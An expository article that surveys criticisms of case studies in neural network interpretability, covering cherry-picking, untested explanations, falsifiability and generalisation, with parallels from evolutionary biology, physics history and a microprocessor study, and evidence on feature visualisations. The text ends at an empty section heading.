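# Cherry-picking, just-so stories and stamp collecting: the criticism of case studies in neural network interpretability

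## Case studies of neural networks and the complaints against them

Neural network interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, the kind of program behind image classifiers and chatbots. Training adjusts a network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs are good. Because no programmer writes the rules the network follows, researchers have to examine it to find out what it computes. Much of what they believe comes from case studies, which are close examinations of one neuron, feature, circuit or behaviour in one network or a few. A case study usually ends in an explanation in words. Case studies produced the field's best-known findings, but critics have long complained that these findings amount to well-chosen pictures with stories attached.

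That criticism combines several charges that need different evidence to settle. Knowing what researchers look at and what they do to it helps to distinguish the charges.

### Neurons, features, circuits and two ways to interfere with them

A network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and outputs a single number, its activation. A neuron might have an activation of 8 for a photograph of a cat and 0 for a photograph of a lawn. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "there is a curve here" or "this text is in French". Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature, but often a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons, represents it better. The activation of neuron A plus half that of neuron B might track car wheels even if neither neuron does alone.

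*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI essay that gave this style of research much of its vocabulary, called features the fundamental unit of neural networks. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, a car detector draws on window detectors at the top of its patch of the image and on wheel detectors at the bottom. The essay also described the main obstacle, the polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things. Its example, from the same classifier, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

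Observing that a neuron activates does not establish that it matters, so researchers intervene on the model. In ablation, they remove or overwrite a component. If setting a neuron to zero makes the model worse at French, the neuron did something for French, but the result does not show what. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the problem with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Ablating a component might spoil the answer because the component carried information about the landmark, the fact that the text is English, or the fact that the sentence is about a location.

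Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark, since the prompts differ only in which landmark they name. Repeating this across the model shows where it holds that information. Using activations saved from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead show where the model represents the language.

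The direction of copying affects which components a researcher finds. Suppose component C fires only when A and B are both right. Copying a good value of A into a bad run restores nothing, because B is still wrong, but copying a bad value of A into a good run breaks the output. Now suppose C needs only one of the two. Copying a bad value of A into a good run does nothing, because B is still right, but copying a good value of A into a bad run restores the output. A researcher who copies in only one direction can therefore miss part of a circuit and report the rest as the whole circuit.

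*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by more than twenty researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, divides the work of interpreting a network into three steps: split the network into parts, describe what a part does, and validate the description. In a typical case study, a researcher picks a component, collects its top-activating examples (the inputs in a dataset on which it is most active), notices what they have in common and writes a label. The researcher then runs some ablations or patches. The published paper shows a handful of examples, the label, perhaps a wiring diagram, and the results of the interventions. The amount of validation varies a great deal, and most of the criticism concerns this step.

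### Four complaints

The simplest complaint is that researchers selected the examples. This can happen without dishonesty, because striking neurons are more likely to be noticed and put in figures. Researchers can answer the complaint by fixing a selection rule before they look, drawing components at random and showing all of them, including the unclear ones. Checking afterwards may not work. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) deals with a different kind of explanation, which states what change to an input would have reversed a decision. It concludes that selection can be statistically indistinguishable from ordinary variation even when the explainer is very open about the procedure. Rerunning the stated procedure does not help much either, since it cannot reveal the alternatives that someone looked at and left out. There seems to be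 no reason why cherry-picking would be easier to detect in pictures of neurons.

Another complaint is that researchers explain a neuron only after seeing what it responds to, and with enough freedom they can always find an explanation that fits. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the examples that most strongly activate a direction in a network's activations often suggest a plausible explanation, even when the direction was chosen arbitrarily.

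In 2020, Olah and colleagues described a neuron that fires on both cats and cars, and wrote that it was not responding to anything the two have in common. In October 2026 one of them, Nick Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the neuron had been misread. He now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's report. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Both readings come from people who already knew what the neuron fires on, so fitting those images is not evidence for one over the other. Tests on new images could distinguish them, using V shapes with no cat or car, and cats and cars with the V painted out.

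Held-out prediction tests an explanation on inputs, interventions or models that played no part in forming it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a 2026 study of small language models, calls for a stricter test, with numerical pass marks set before the analysis. It argues that without them, a sceptical reader cannot tell a researcher who has found a mechanism from one who has fitted a story to noise.

Another complaint is that some labels cannot be refuted, a worry that *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) extended to much of the field. Some labels are too vague to refute, such as "related to social situations", which fits almost any paragraph. But even a precise label can be hard to test. In the online debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant objects that the "French neuron", which fires on French text, may be doing something inexplicable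 that happens only when the text is French. Finding more French sentences on which the neuron fires would not settle this. The defender largely concedes the point, adding that the original work looked at only one collection of text and that there are several French neurons, some far more important than others. He claims only that a network with a French neuron has more structure than a random one.

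*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example. A hypothetical translation model is trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One of its neurons drives the choice of the masculine article in Spanish. That neuron could represent "doctor" or "male", since both labels fit every sentence in the data. The difference matters because the model infers gender from profession if the neuron represents "doctor", but not if it represents "male". Only a sentence with a female doctor or a male nurse can refute either label. Researchers can answer this complaint by choosing a label specific enough to determine which inputs should not activate the neuron, then searching those inputs for exceptions.

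The last complaint is that the finding does not generalise. Within one network, a result may hold only for the prompts the researcher tried, and Heimersheim and Nanda say explicitly that patching results do not support claims about behaviour on other prompts. Across networks, a study of one model has a sample size of one. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that interpretability researchers mostly want general claims, yet nobody can say what a representative sample of language models would look like. It is also unclear what counts as finding the same circuit in two networks. The numbering of components within a layer is arbitrary, so a claim has to specify what carries over: the circuit's function, when it appears in training, its position, its relations to other parts, or the geometry of its weights.

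Trott tested whether findings about a very simple component generalise across models. The component was the attention head that looks back at the immediately preceding token. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that fetch information from earlier text, and a token is a word or piece of one. He took four sizes of the Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each from different random starts. The behaviour emerged at around 1,000 training steps in nearly all the runs, and a single curve over training time accounted for 95% of the variance in its strength. The heads' location in the network varied a good deal more, so the timing generalised but the location did so only partly. However, Trott measured where the heads look, which doesn't show what they do, and all the models shared an architecture and training data.

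One of the complaints can apply to a case study when the others don't. For example, the label on a hand-picked neuron may still be accurate, and choosing a neuron at random doesn't guarantee that its label will hold in any other network.

### What six good pictures prove

The complaint about selection is the easiest to illustrate with arithmetic. If 2% of the neurons in a layer of 10,000 are clean, meaning that a person could say in a phrase what they respond to, the layer has 200 clean neurons. A figure needs only six, so a paper could fill one with clean neurons even though 98% of the layer is not clean.

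In another layer of the same size, 90% of the neurons might be clean. A paper on that layer could include an equally good figure, so hand-picked pictures cannot help a reader decide which layer they came from. One good example is enough to refute the claim that no neuron ever has a nameable meaning, but it doesn't show how common such neurons are.

How much the six pictures reveal about the layer depends on how the neurons were selected. If the six had been drawn at random from a layer where 2% of neurons are clean, the chance that all of them would be clean is 0.02 to the sixth power, or about one in 16 billion. The same pictures would then be overwhelming evidence against a 2% share.

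Suppose someone draws 50 neurons at random and finds 30 clean. The best estimate of the share of clean neurons is 60%. The standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 50, about 0.07, and 1.96 standard errors either side gives a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 74%. Because the interval extends below 50%, the sample doesn't establish that most neurons are clean, but it rules out shares of 2% and 90%. With 500 neurons and the same proportion, the interval would shrink to about 56% to 64%.

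The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the judge can find a theme in anything, the 60% reflects the judge's leniency, and mixing in unmarked meaningless directions would show how many of those also pass. A clean neuron also isn't necessarily an important one.

The argument over Cammarata's essay is partly about frequency. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easily interpretable, whereas 99–100% are in an improved model of the same size trained on the same data. A gallery of selected neurons could not support that figure, but a count of the whole layer could. So could a random sample of about 370 neurons with no failures, which is the size needed to raise the lower end of a 95% interval to 99%. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, in his reply to the essay, put researchers' understanding of the inner workings of top models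 at less than 0.01%. Cammarata's figure is the share of neurons in one layer that a person can name, while Hilton's is the share of a large model's workings that anyone can explain, so the two do not contradict each other.

### A hostile essay and a friendly review

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make nearly all of these complaints in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the two ask funders and laboratories to scale this kind of work down. Pictures of what neurons respond to are often abstract and strange when they aren't cherry-picked. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear theme, but the theme disappeared when researchers switched to another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and found a group of components involved in one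 task, but the components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that of the findings that caused excitement, "none have stood the test of time".

The individual cases are serious, but they do not all support the same complaint. The BERT label failed a test on new data, which means that it was open to refutation all along; a finding cannot be both unfalsifiable and falsified. And "none" is a very strong word to rest on five lines of research, when the essay does not explain how it chose them. A list of failures has the same standing as a gallery of successes. It proves that failures exist. (Hendrycks also has a stake in the alternative that the essay recommends, representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons at once and which he helped to develop.)

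The essay also argues that case studies would leave out too much even if every one were correct. A large model's weights fill terabytes, and an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a paragraph, so the explanation must omit rare cases, where much of the danger lies.

Sharkey and colleagues are harder to dismiss as hostile, since many of them produce case studies themselves. Yet *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls it regrettably commonplace in the field to conflate hypotheses with conclusions. A description of what a component does should count as a hypothesis, the review holds, until it makes good predictions about the network's behaviour. It lists ways to check:

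- predict a component's activations on other inputs, or the effect of ablating it;
- predict unusual failures, or build an input that causes one;
- replace part of the network with a handmade substitute and see whether it behaves the same;
- try the method on a toy network whose workings people already know, because they wrote them;
- use the explanation to achieve some engineering goal.

Many studies use a weaker check, applying a second method of description to see whether it agrees with the first. Disagreement is informative, but two methods can agree because they share a bias.

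Later writers still treat the matter as open. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems for statisticians, notes that many current findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement, and names cherry-picking as a concern. Lee and colleagues add that interventions on a supposed feature often change several behaviours at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one.

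Defenders of case studies maintain that careful description is scientific. Olah and colleagues compared their work to the discovery of cells under the microscope, which was also a qualitative result. They argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. Some critics allow for such descriptive work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls for statistical controls on explanations but exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses. The exemption helps only if a paper makes clear which of its claims are still hypotheses.

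## Stamp collecting and just-so stories in older sciences

Critics of interpretability borrowed the phrases "just-so stories" and "stamp collecting" from older disputes in science. Biologists were accusing each other of telling just-so stories long before anyone looked inside a neural network, and physicists have looked down on scientists who only collect facts for even longer. Those disputes also produced some useful replies and at least one very good experiment.

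### The remark about physics

People usually credit "All science is either physics or stamp collecting" to Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus and died in 1937. The jibe is that physicists find general laws while everyone else collects and sorts specimens. The earliest printed source in Quote Investigator's *Quote Origin* (2015) is *The Social Function of Science* (1939), in which the crystallographer J. D. Bernal wrote that Rutherford used to divide science this way, without presenting it as an exact quotation. In 1945 the philosopher Max Black repeated it as an epigram attributed to Rutherford. A 1952 article in the *New Zealand Science Review* has the familiar wording but credits it to an unnamed person overheard after one of Rutherford's lectures. According to Today in Science History, J. B. Birks printed the same words, without a citation, in a 1962 book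 about Rutherford.

Quote Investigator did not find the saying in any book, article or interview of Rutherford's, and thinks that all the later versions may go back to Bernal. Bernal is a decent witness, since he worked in Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge for about ten years. Rutherford probably did say something of the kind, but nobody can confirm the exact wording.

The physicist Chad Orzel answered the remark in 2014 by pointing out that the other sciences had to collect a huge number of "stamps" before anyone could see the patterns in them. His main example is Darwin, who studied a wide range of organisms in obsessive detail. The answer is fair, but it justifies a collection by the theory that eventually came out of it, and a collector cannot know in advance whether any theory will.

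Interpretability researchers have had the same argument without mentioning stamp collecting. *Interpretability through two lenses*, an online essay, complains that the search for features and circuits adds to the complexity of language models, since it turns up millions of features that someone then has to interpret. The essay favors something like thermodynamics, where a few quantities such as pressure and temperature describe an enormous number of molecules. One commenter objected that dangerous failures are often narrow. If a one-sentence rhyme can get a model to ignore its safeguards, a quantity averaged over millions of parameters will not reveal that weakness. Someone who worries about rare failures may therefore need to study particular cases even if general laws exist.

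### Spandrels, bluebirds and fingerprints

Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* (1902) are children's tales about how animals got their features. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould borrowed the title in 1978 to mock plausible but untested evolutionary explanations (Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues, 2026, *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable*). Gould and Lewontin (1979) made a fuller attack in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, criticising the habit of breaking an organism into separate traits and explaining each as designed by natural selection for a purpose.

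They began with the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice. A spandrel is the tapering triangular space left where two rounded arches meet at right angles under a dome. St Mark's has four under its great dome, each with a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water, who represents one of the biblical rivers. Any dome set on four arches leaves four such spaces, and the mosaicists merely used them, though the pictures fit so well that a visitor might suppose the builders made the spaces to hold them.

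Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists often made the visitor's mistake. A museum label in Boston suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* used its tiny front legs to help itself up from the ground. Perhaps it did, but the legs may have shrunk only as a side effect of growth that favoured the head and hind limbs, in which case this use would not explain their size. Someone studying a network can make the same mistake, because training may have shaped a neuron mainly for a job other than the one an ablation reveals.

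Gould and Lewontin's most detailed case concerns mountain bluebirds. David Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was away, then counted the resident's attacks when he returned. He did this three times at each nest, ten days apart, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. In the first trial, the males attacked the dummy and, to a lesser extent, their own mates. They attacked both much less in the later trials. Barash explained the decline by arguing that a male has most reason to fear a rival before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might instead have learned that the dummy was not a live bird. Because both males first saw the dummy before laying, the data could not distinguish between these explanations. Barash could have tested them by showing the dummy to some males for the first time after laying.

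Other researchers then repeated the study with eastern bluebirds, and the males never attacked their mates. The researchers kept Barash's explanation and suggested that replacement mates are scarce for eastern bluebirds but plentiful for the species Barash studied, so only males of that species can risk being jealous. They added that any careful study would presumably agree with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin questioned the use of a theory that could not fail.

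Someone could have tested the new story by counting the unpaired females in both species, but no result could have refuted the researchers' belief that some adaptive story would turn out to be right. Gould and Lewontin's paper includes an adaptive story that was refuted within minutes. Herbert Spencer told Francis Galton that the ridges of a fingerprint must protect the delicate openings of the sweat glands between them, and Galton replied that the openings run along the tops of the ridges.

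Defenders of adaptive explanation have mostly argued about individual stories. Queller (1995), in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, conceded that biologists in the 1970s had produced hypotheses faster than evidence, but maintained that what Gould and Lewontin called stories were ordinary hypotheses, and that testing takes time. Costello and colleagues list three hypotheses from evolutionary psychology that researchers tested and refuted, including the idea that genes for male homosexuality spread because gay men help to raise their relatives' children. They also suggest checking whether a prediction tests a hypothesis by asking whether the hypothesis could still be true if the prediction failed. Their three examples don't show how many other such hypotheses have been seriously tested.

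A better reply is to use the story to predict a new fact. Scientific American gives the example of judging heights. An older theory predicted that people overestimate a vertical distance when they look up from the bottom. Researchers reasoning from evolution predicted a larger overestimate from the top, because falls are more dangerous than climbs. Russell Jackson and Lawrence Cormack tested this in 2007 and found the larger error at the top. The evolutionary story had not been fitted to that result, and a rival theory predicted otherwise, so the test could have shown the story to be wrong.

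Even many such successes would not show how often adaptation is the right kind of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* describes how Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed to find out. They would test many traits against the same standard, each time comparing a model that contains only natural selection with one that adds other influences. They searched the literature for analyses that met their requirements and found four. They would also have to decide which species and populations to include, which is the problem Trott raised about choosing a representative sample of language models.

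### A chip in place of a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a device that engineers already understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 of its transistors. They treated the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were three behaviours of an animal.

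First they jammed the chip's transistors in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Nearly half the transistors made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game, and 186 each stopped exactly one game. The transistors do simple jobs such as helping to add two numbers, and some games happen to need a particular one while starting up. From these results, a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specialized for Donkey Kong.

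They then looked at what individual transistors respond to. A few switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, much as some cells in the visual system respond to brightness. Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five transistors they displayed was directly related to pixel brightness. The correlation probably came from differences between stages of the game. A researcher who labels a neuron from its top-activating examples relies on much the same kind of evidence.

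Averaging the activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms that looked similar to those of a real brain, although they were by-products of the computation. A statistical method that tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another got some connections right. It found that the registers, which are small stores for numbers, influence the accumulator, where results collect. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall, and during Donkey Kong it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

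Finally, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six underlying patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. They say openly that they chose six because it gave the most interpretable results, and that they selected particularly interpretable matches to show. Even with some cherry-picking, they learned little from this method about how the chip computes.

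An electrical engineering student would explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded signals then switch on the parts that carry out the instruction, such as the unit that adds the contents of two registers. That unit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the analyses recovered this hierarchy, even with perfect data.

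A defender of case studies might warn against applying the chip study to neural networks too quickly, with some justification. Jonas and Kording suggest that damaging transistors would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running. Interpretability researchers can do something close to that with activation patching. The study therefore counts more against ablation across a whole task, and against labels based on what a neuron responds to, than against careful patching. But the chip should have been an easy case, because it has one type of transistor, no randomness and only a few thousand parts.

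### In defence of description

Critics have long dismissed descriptive work in biology as "merely" descriptive. Marincola (2007), in *In support of descriptive studies; relevance to translational research*, replied that scientists who insist on testing hypotheses skip the careful observation needed to find one worth testing. Arturo Casadevall, a former editor of the journal *Infection and Immunity*, goes further in a 2025 interview, *Arturo Casadevall Speaks on Curiosity, Resilience, and Scientific Integrity*. He argues that discovering a mechanism still means describing it, so one could call all science descriptive. That may be a good answer to a referee who objects to a paper only because it is descriptive, but it doesn't help distinguish good descriptions from bad ones.

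In *Would Harvey, Sulston, and Darwin Get Funded Today?*, Rajan appeals to famous cases such as William Harvey's account of the circulation of the blood and John Sulston's tree of the cell divisions by which a tiny worm grows from an egg. Both are quite different from a set of hand-picked neurons. Harvey tied off blood vessels to see which side swelled, and calculated that the heart pumps far more blood than the body could make from food. Sulston and his colleagues traced every cell, so their examples could not have been cherry-picked.

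Olah and Jermyn give the most developed defence from inside interpretability in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They argue that young sciences are usually qualitative, and that researchers trained in mature ones bring the wrong instincts. They cite the discovery of cells, as *Zoom In* did, and add that counting white blood cells came only much later. They say that spectral lines, the bright or dark lines at particular colours in the light from a chemical element, were also a qualitative discovery that became properly quantitative only when Niels Bohr connected the lines with the orbits of electrons.

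The history of spectral lines is less convenient than that. Bohr published his theory in 1913, but in 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer had already found a formula for the wavelengths of the visible lines of hydrogen:

wavelength = 364.56 nm × n² / (n² − 4)

With n = 3, 4, 5 and 6, Balmer's formula gives 656.2, 486.1, 434.0 and 410.1 nanometres, the four lines he had fitted. With n = 7 it gives 397.0, and he learned afterwards that astronomers had already observed a line there. Balmer had no idea why the formula worked, so a follower of Rutherford could call it stamp collecting. But it correctly predicted a line he had not used in the fit, which was possible because other people had measured the lines precisely. The example supports patient description without a theory, though it gives little support for doing without numbers.

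Olah and Jermyn make a good case against trusting numbers too early. They cite Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with nearly the same averages, spread and correlation. When plotted, one is an ordinary scatter, one a smooth curve, one a straight line with a stray point, and one a vertical stack with a single point far off to the side. They complain that some interpretability papers define a measure, assert that it tracks some interesting property, and then measure it very rigorously, even though the assertion is the weak point. They admit that they once misjudged a change to the training of feature dictionaries, which looked promising in summary statistics until they inspected the features.

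They also argue that a single number can help researchers choose between two known hypotheses, but cannot lead them to one that nobody has thought of. A nineteenth-century physicist listing possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions, and no measurement designed to choose among the listed sources would have added them. Interpretability researchers are still unsure whether "feature" is the right basic idea, so on this view they need to look at rich data before deciding what to count.

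### Patterns too striking to be noise

Olah and Jermyn argue that researchers can tell a qualitative finding is real by the "signal of structure", a pattern so complex and detailed that it must reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody understands it yet. Their examples are the cells that Robert Hooke saw through his microscope, the dreamlike pictures that people made in 2015 by altering images to excite a network's neurons, and the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1. They say such findings count even when cherry-picked. Hooke's cells would be just as real if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first and never mentioned them.

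This argument works against chance as an explanation. If noise would produce a given pattern once in 10²⁰ attempts, a researcher who looks in a million places and publishes only the best one has at most a 1 in 10¹⁴ chance of being fooled by noise. But the calculation doesn't account for a fault in the instrument or the observer, which can produce the same elaborate pattern every time.

Cells and spectral lines are famous because they turned out to be real, so they are a selected sample. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected as a slight brightening of a faint spark or a glowing screen. Other scientists soon reported seeing them too. Blondlot spread the rays with an aluminium prism and measured where the different components fell. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited him and secretly removed the prism in the dark,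 and the readings did not change.

Giovanni Schiaparelli mapped straight lines across Mars from 1877 onwards, and Percival Lowell later drew hundreds of these "canals", joined in a network that he took for an irrigation system. The network was too regular to have formed from random marks. In 1903 Walter Maunder and J. E. Evans had schoolboys sit at various distances from a picture of Mars with no canals and copy it. Many of the boys drew straight lines where the picture had only small irregular marks. In 1965 the spacecraft Mariner 4 photographed craters on Mars but no canals.

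Olah and Jermyn can answer that their definition already excludes both cases, because it requires that the structure could not have come from any other source. They apply this condition to saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. These maps can look detailed, but with some methods most of the detail comes from the original image, so it is not evidence about the network. The exclusion depends mostly on this condition, since Lowell's map was complex enough but had no check on the observer.

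Weights are easier to check than Martian canals were, since anyone can load the same file and plot the same numbers without straining to see them. Pictures made by exciting neurons need more care, because their structure could come partly from the starting image or from the procedure that alters it. Running the same procedure on a network with random weights is one way to check. A pattern that passes such checks is real, but its label may still be wrong. For example, the finding that 186 of the chip's transistors each stopped a single game was reproducible, but it would have been wrong to label each one as the transistor for that game.

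## Neurons in an image classifier: selected pictures and curve detectors

The best-known pictures in interpretability come from feature visualisation, in which a researcher builds an image to activate one neuron as strongly as possible. A program starts from random noise and works out whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the neuron's activation. It adjusts all the pixels slightly accordingly, then repeats the process many times. On its own, this tends to produce something like coloured static, so researchers add constraints, such as shifting and rotating the image slightly at each step, that favour patterns people can recognise.

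Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert refined the method on InceptionV1 in a 2017 article, *Feature Visualization*. They argued that it separates what activates a neuron from what tends to appear alongside it. If a neuron's top-activating photographs all show dogs on grass, a researcher can't tell whether the dog or the grass matters, but an image built from noise should contain only what raises the activation. They also warned that the method would never give a satisfactory understanding by itself.

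Three years later, *Zoom In* made three much larger claims: that networks consist of features people can understand, that the weights join these features into circuits people can also understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann's claim about how cells form turned out to be badly wrong.

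Olah and colleagues also proposed judging this kind of work as empirical science, in which researchers study a network as a biologist studies an organism and make claims that observation could refute. Other researchers preferred to score interpretability methods on benchmarks or to test whether explanations help users. Olah and colleagues accepted that a claim about a circuit of a dozen features covers very little of a network, but hoped that enough such claims would eventually add up to an account of the whole.

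### Casper's charge

In 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, accused both publications of cherry-picking. He first compared the images on the cover of the 2017 article, which are easy to describe, with random visualisations from a deep layer of Inception-v4, which look much murkier. He said that in his experience the murky ones are typical. The comparison is a little unfair, because Inception-v4 is a later network than the one the article mostly studied.

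His complaint about circuits is more serious. A network contains a vast number of groups of neurons that someone could present as a circuit, and Olah and colleagues showed a few without correcting for how many they might have considered. InceptionV1 has roughly seven thousand units (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*). A unit here is one detector, which the network applies at every position in the image. Seven thousand units make about 24.5 million pairs. If one pair in a million showed a striking relationship by chance, a patient researcher could find about two dozen examples.

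Casper also complained that papers in this tradition rarely explain why they study the tasks they do. Researchers could have tried several tasks and written up the one that gave a neat answer, and a reader would have no way to know.

He objected to resting conclusions on these stories in work that is supposed to protect people from dangerous systems, but he didn't conclude that they were false, and he called several of them great hypotheses. He made an exception for the research on curve detectors, which he considered thorough enough to leave little room for plausible doubt. Still, he cautioned that detecting curves is a very simple task, so success there is little evidence that the approach can handle hard ones.

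### What people can predict from the pictures

If a picture explains a neuron, someone who has seen the picture should be able to predict what else will excite the neuron. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that did the opposite, then chose which of two new photographs would excite the unit more. The example images were feature visualisations in some trials and ordinary photographs in others.

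Participants scored 82% with visualisations and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Their correct answers were also nearly four seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. The visualisations are therefore informative, but less so than the photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. The questions were also about photographs, which could give photographs an advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images, which seems right to me as a description of what the published pictures are for.

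The same experiment tested whether the well-known pictures are unrepresentative. Borowski and colleagues compared units that the 2017 article had singled out as easy to interpret with units drawn at random. (For two layers they had to pick the units themselves, because the article included none.) People did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is modest evidence against Casper's complaint about the cover images. The experiment had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants could also choose correctly without a clear idea of what the unit responds to, and the researchers admit that they were often surprised when participants got the answer right.

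Zimmermann and colleagues ran a much larger version online, with nine image models and 767 randomly selected units. Photographs led to higher scores than visualisations in every model, at around 80%. Bigger models and bigger training sets did not improve scores, and the newest designs scored lower than InceptionV1.

All these scores come from easy questions, in which one photograph was among those that activated the unit most in the whole dataset and the other was among those that activated it least. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues also tried less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were visualisations. They checked whether the less extreme images belonged to a separate cluster of activations, which would have made the questions unfair, but found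 a single smooth distribution. Studying the extremes of a unit's range therefore apparently reveals rather little about the rest of it.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualisation can be completely misleading. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. An added component detects with over 99% accuracy whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image. It passes on the signal from a feather unit for photographs and from a doughnut unit for synthetic images. When they scrambled the visualisations of InceptionV1's entire last layer in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a component, so the demonstration mainly matters to anyone who wants to audit a network that somebody else built.

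Geirhos and colleagues devised a different check for ordinary networks. Each unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 stands for one class, so nobody disputes what it should respond to. They compared how photographs and visualisations of the same class activate the earlier layers, scaling the results so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored about 0. In those layers, a picture built to excite the cat unit resembled a photograph of a cat no more than a photograph of a pizza does. The check is less informative about curve detectors, which sit only a few layers from the pixels.

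Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what extreme examples can guarantee. Suppose a unit's activation runs from 0 to 10, and a researcher knows only which images produce those two values. Predicting 5 for every other image guarantees an error of at most 5. They showed that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because another unit can share the same two extreme images and behave quite differently on other images. This is a worst case, and real researchers look at more than two images, but it explains why these pictures are best used to suggest hypotheses, as Geirhos and colleagues recommend.

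### Whether selective neurons matter

A label can be accurate even though the neuron contributes little to the network's performance. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the neurons that respond mainly to one class are the ones that matter. They measured class selectivity as

selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (highest class average + average over the other classes)

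A unit with an average activation of 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

They then ablated units one at a time and measured the damage. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In a network that classifies small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. This was mostly because of a pattern in the early layers. Selective units were no more important than other units in a larger network trained on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs also used to train InceptionV1.

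Ablation can hide the importance of what a neuron does, because removing one of two interchangeable neurons does no damage even if the network needs at least one of them. It also tests only a trained network, so it cannot show whether the network had to develop selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos describe their 2020 study, which avoided both problems by penalising class selectivity during training. The networks still worked largely without it, and some performed better.

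These results do not refute *Zoom In*, whose claims concern features. A curve detector responds to clocks, cups and wheels, so it would probably score low on class selectivity even if it detected curves reliably. Morcos and colleagues state that they did not test selectivity for features. Leavitt and Morcos suggest testing it by ablating neurons that respond to curves and checking whether accuracy on round objects falls in proportion to how selective the neurons were. The studies do undermine the assumption that a neuron is important because someone can name what it responds to.

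### Seven arguments for curve detectors

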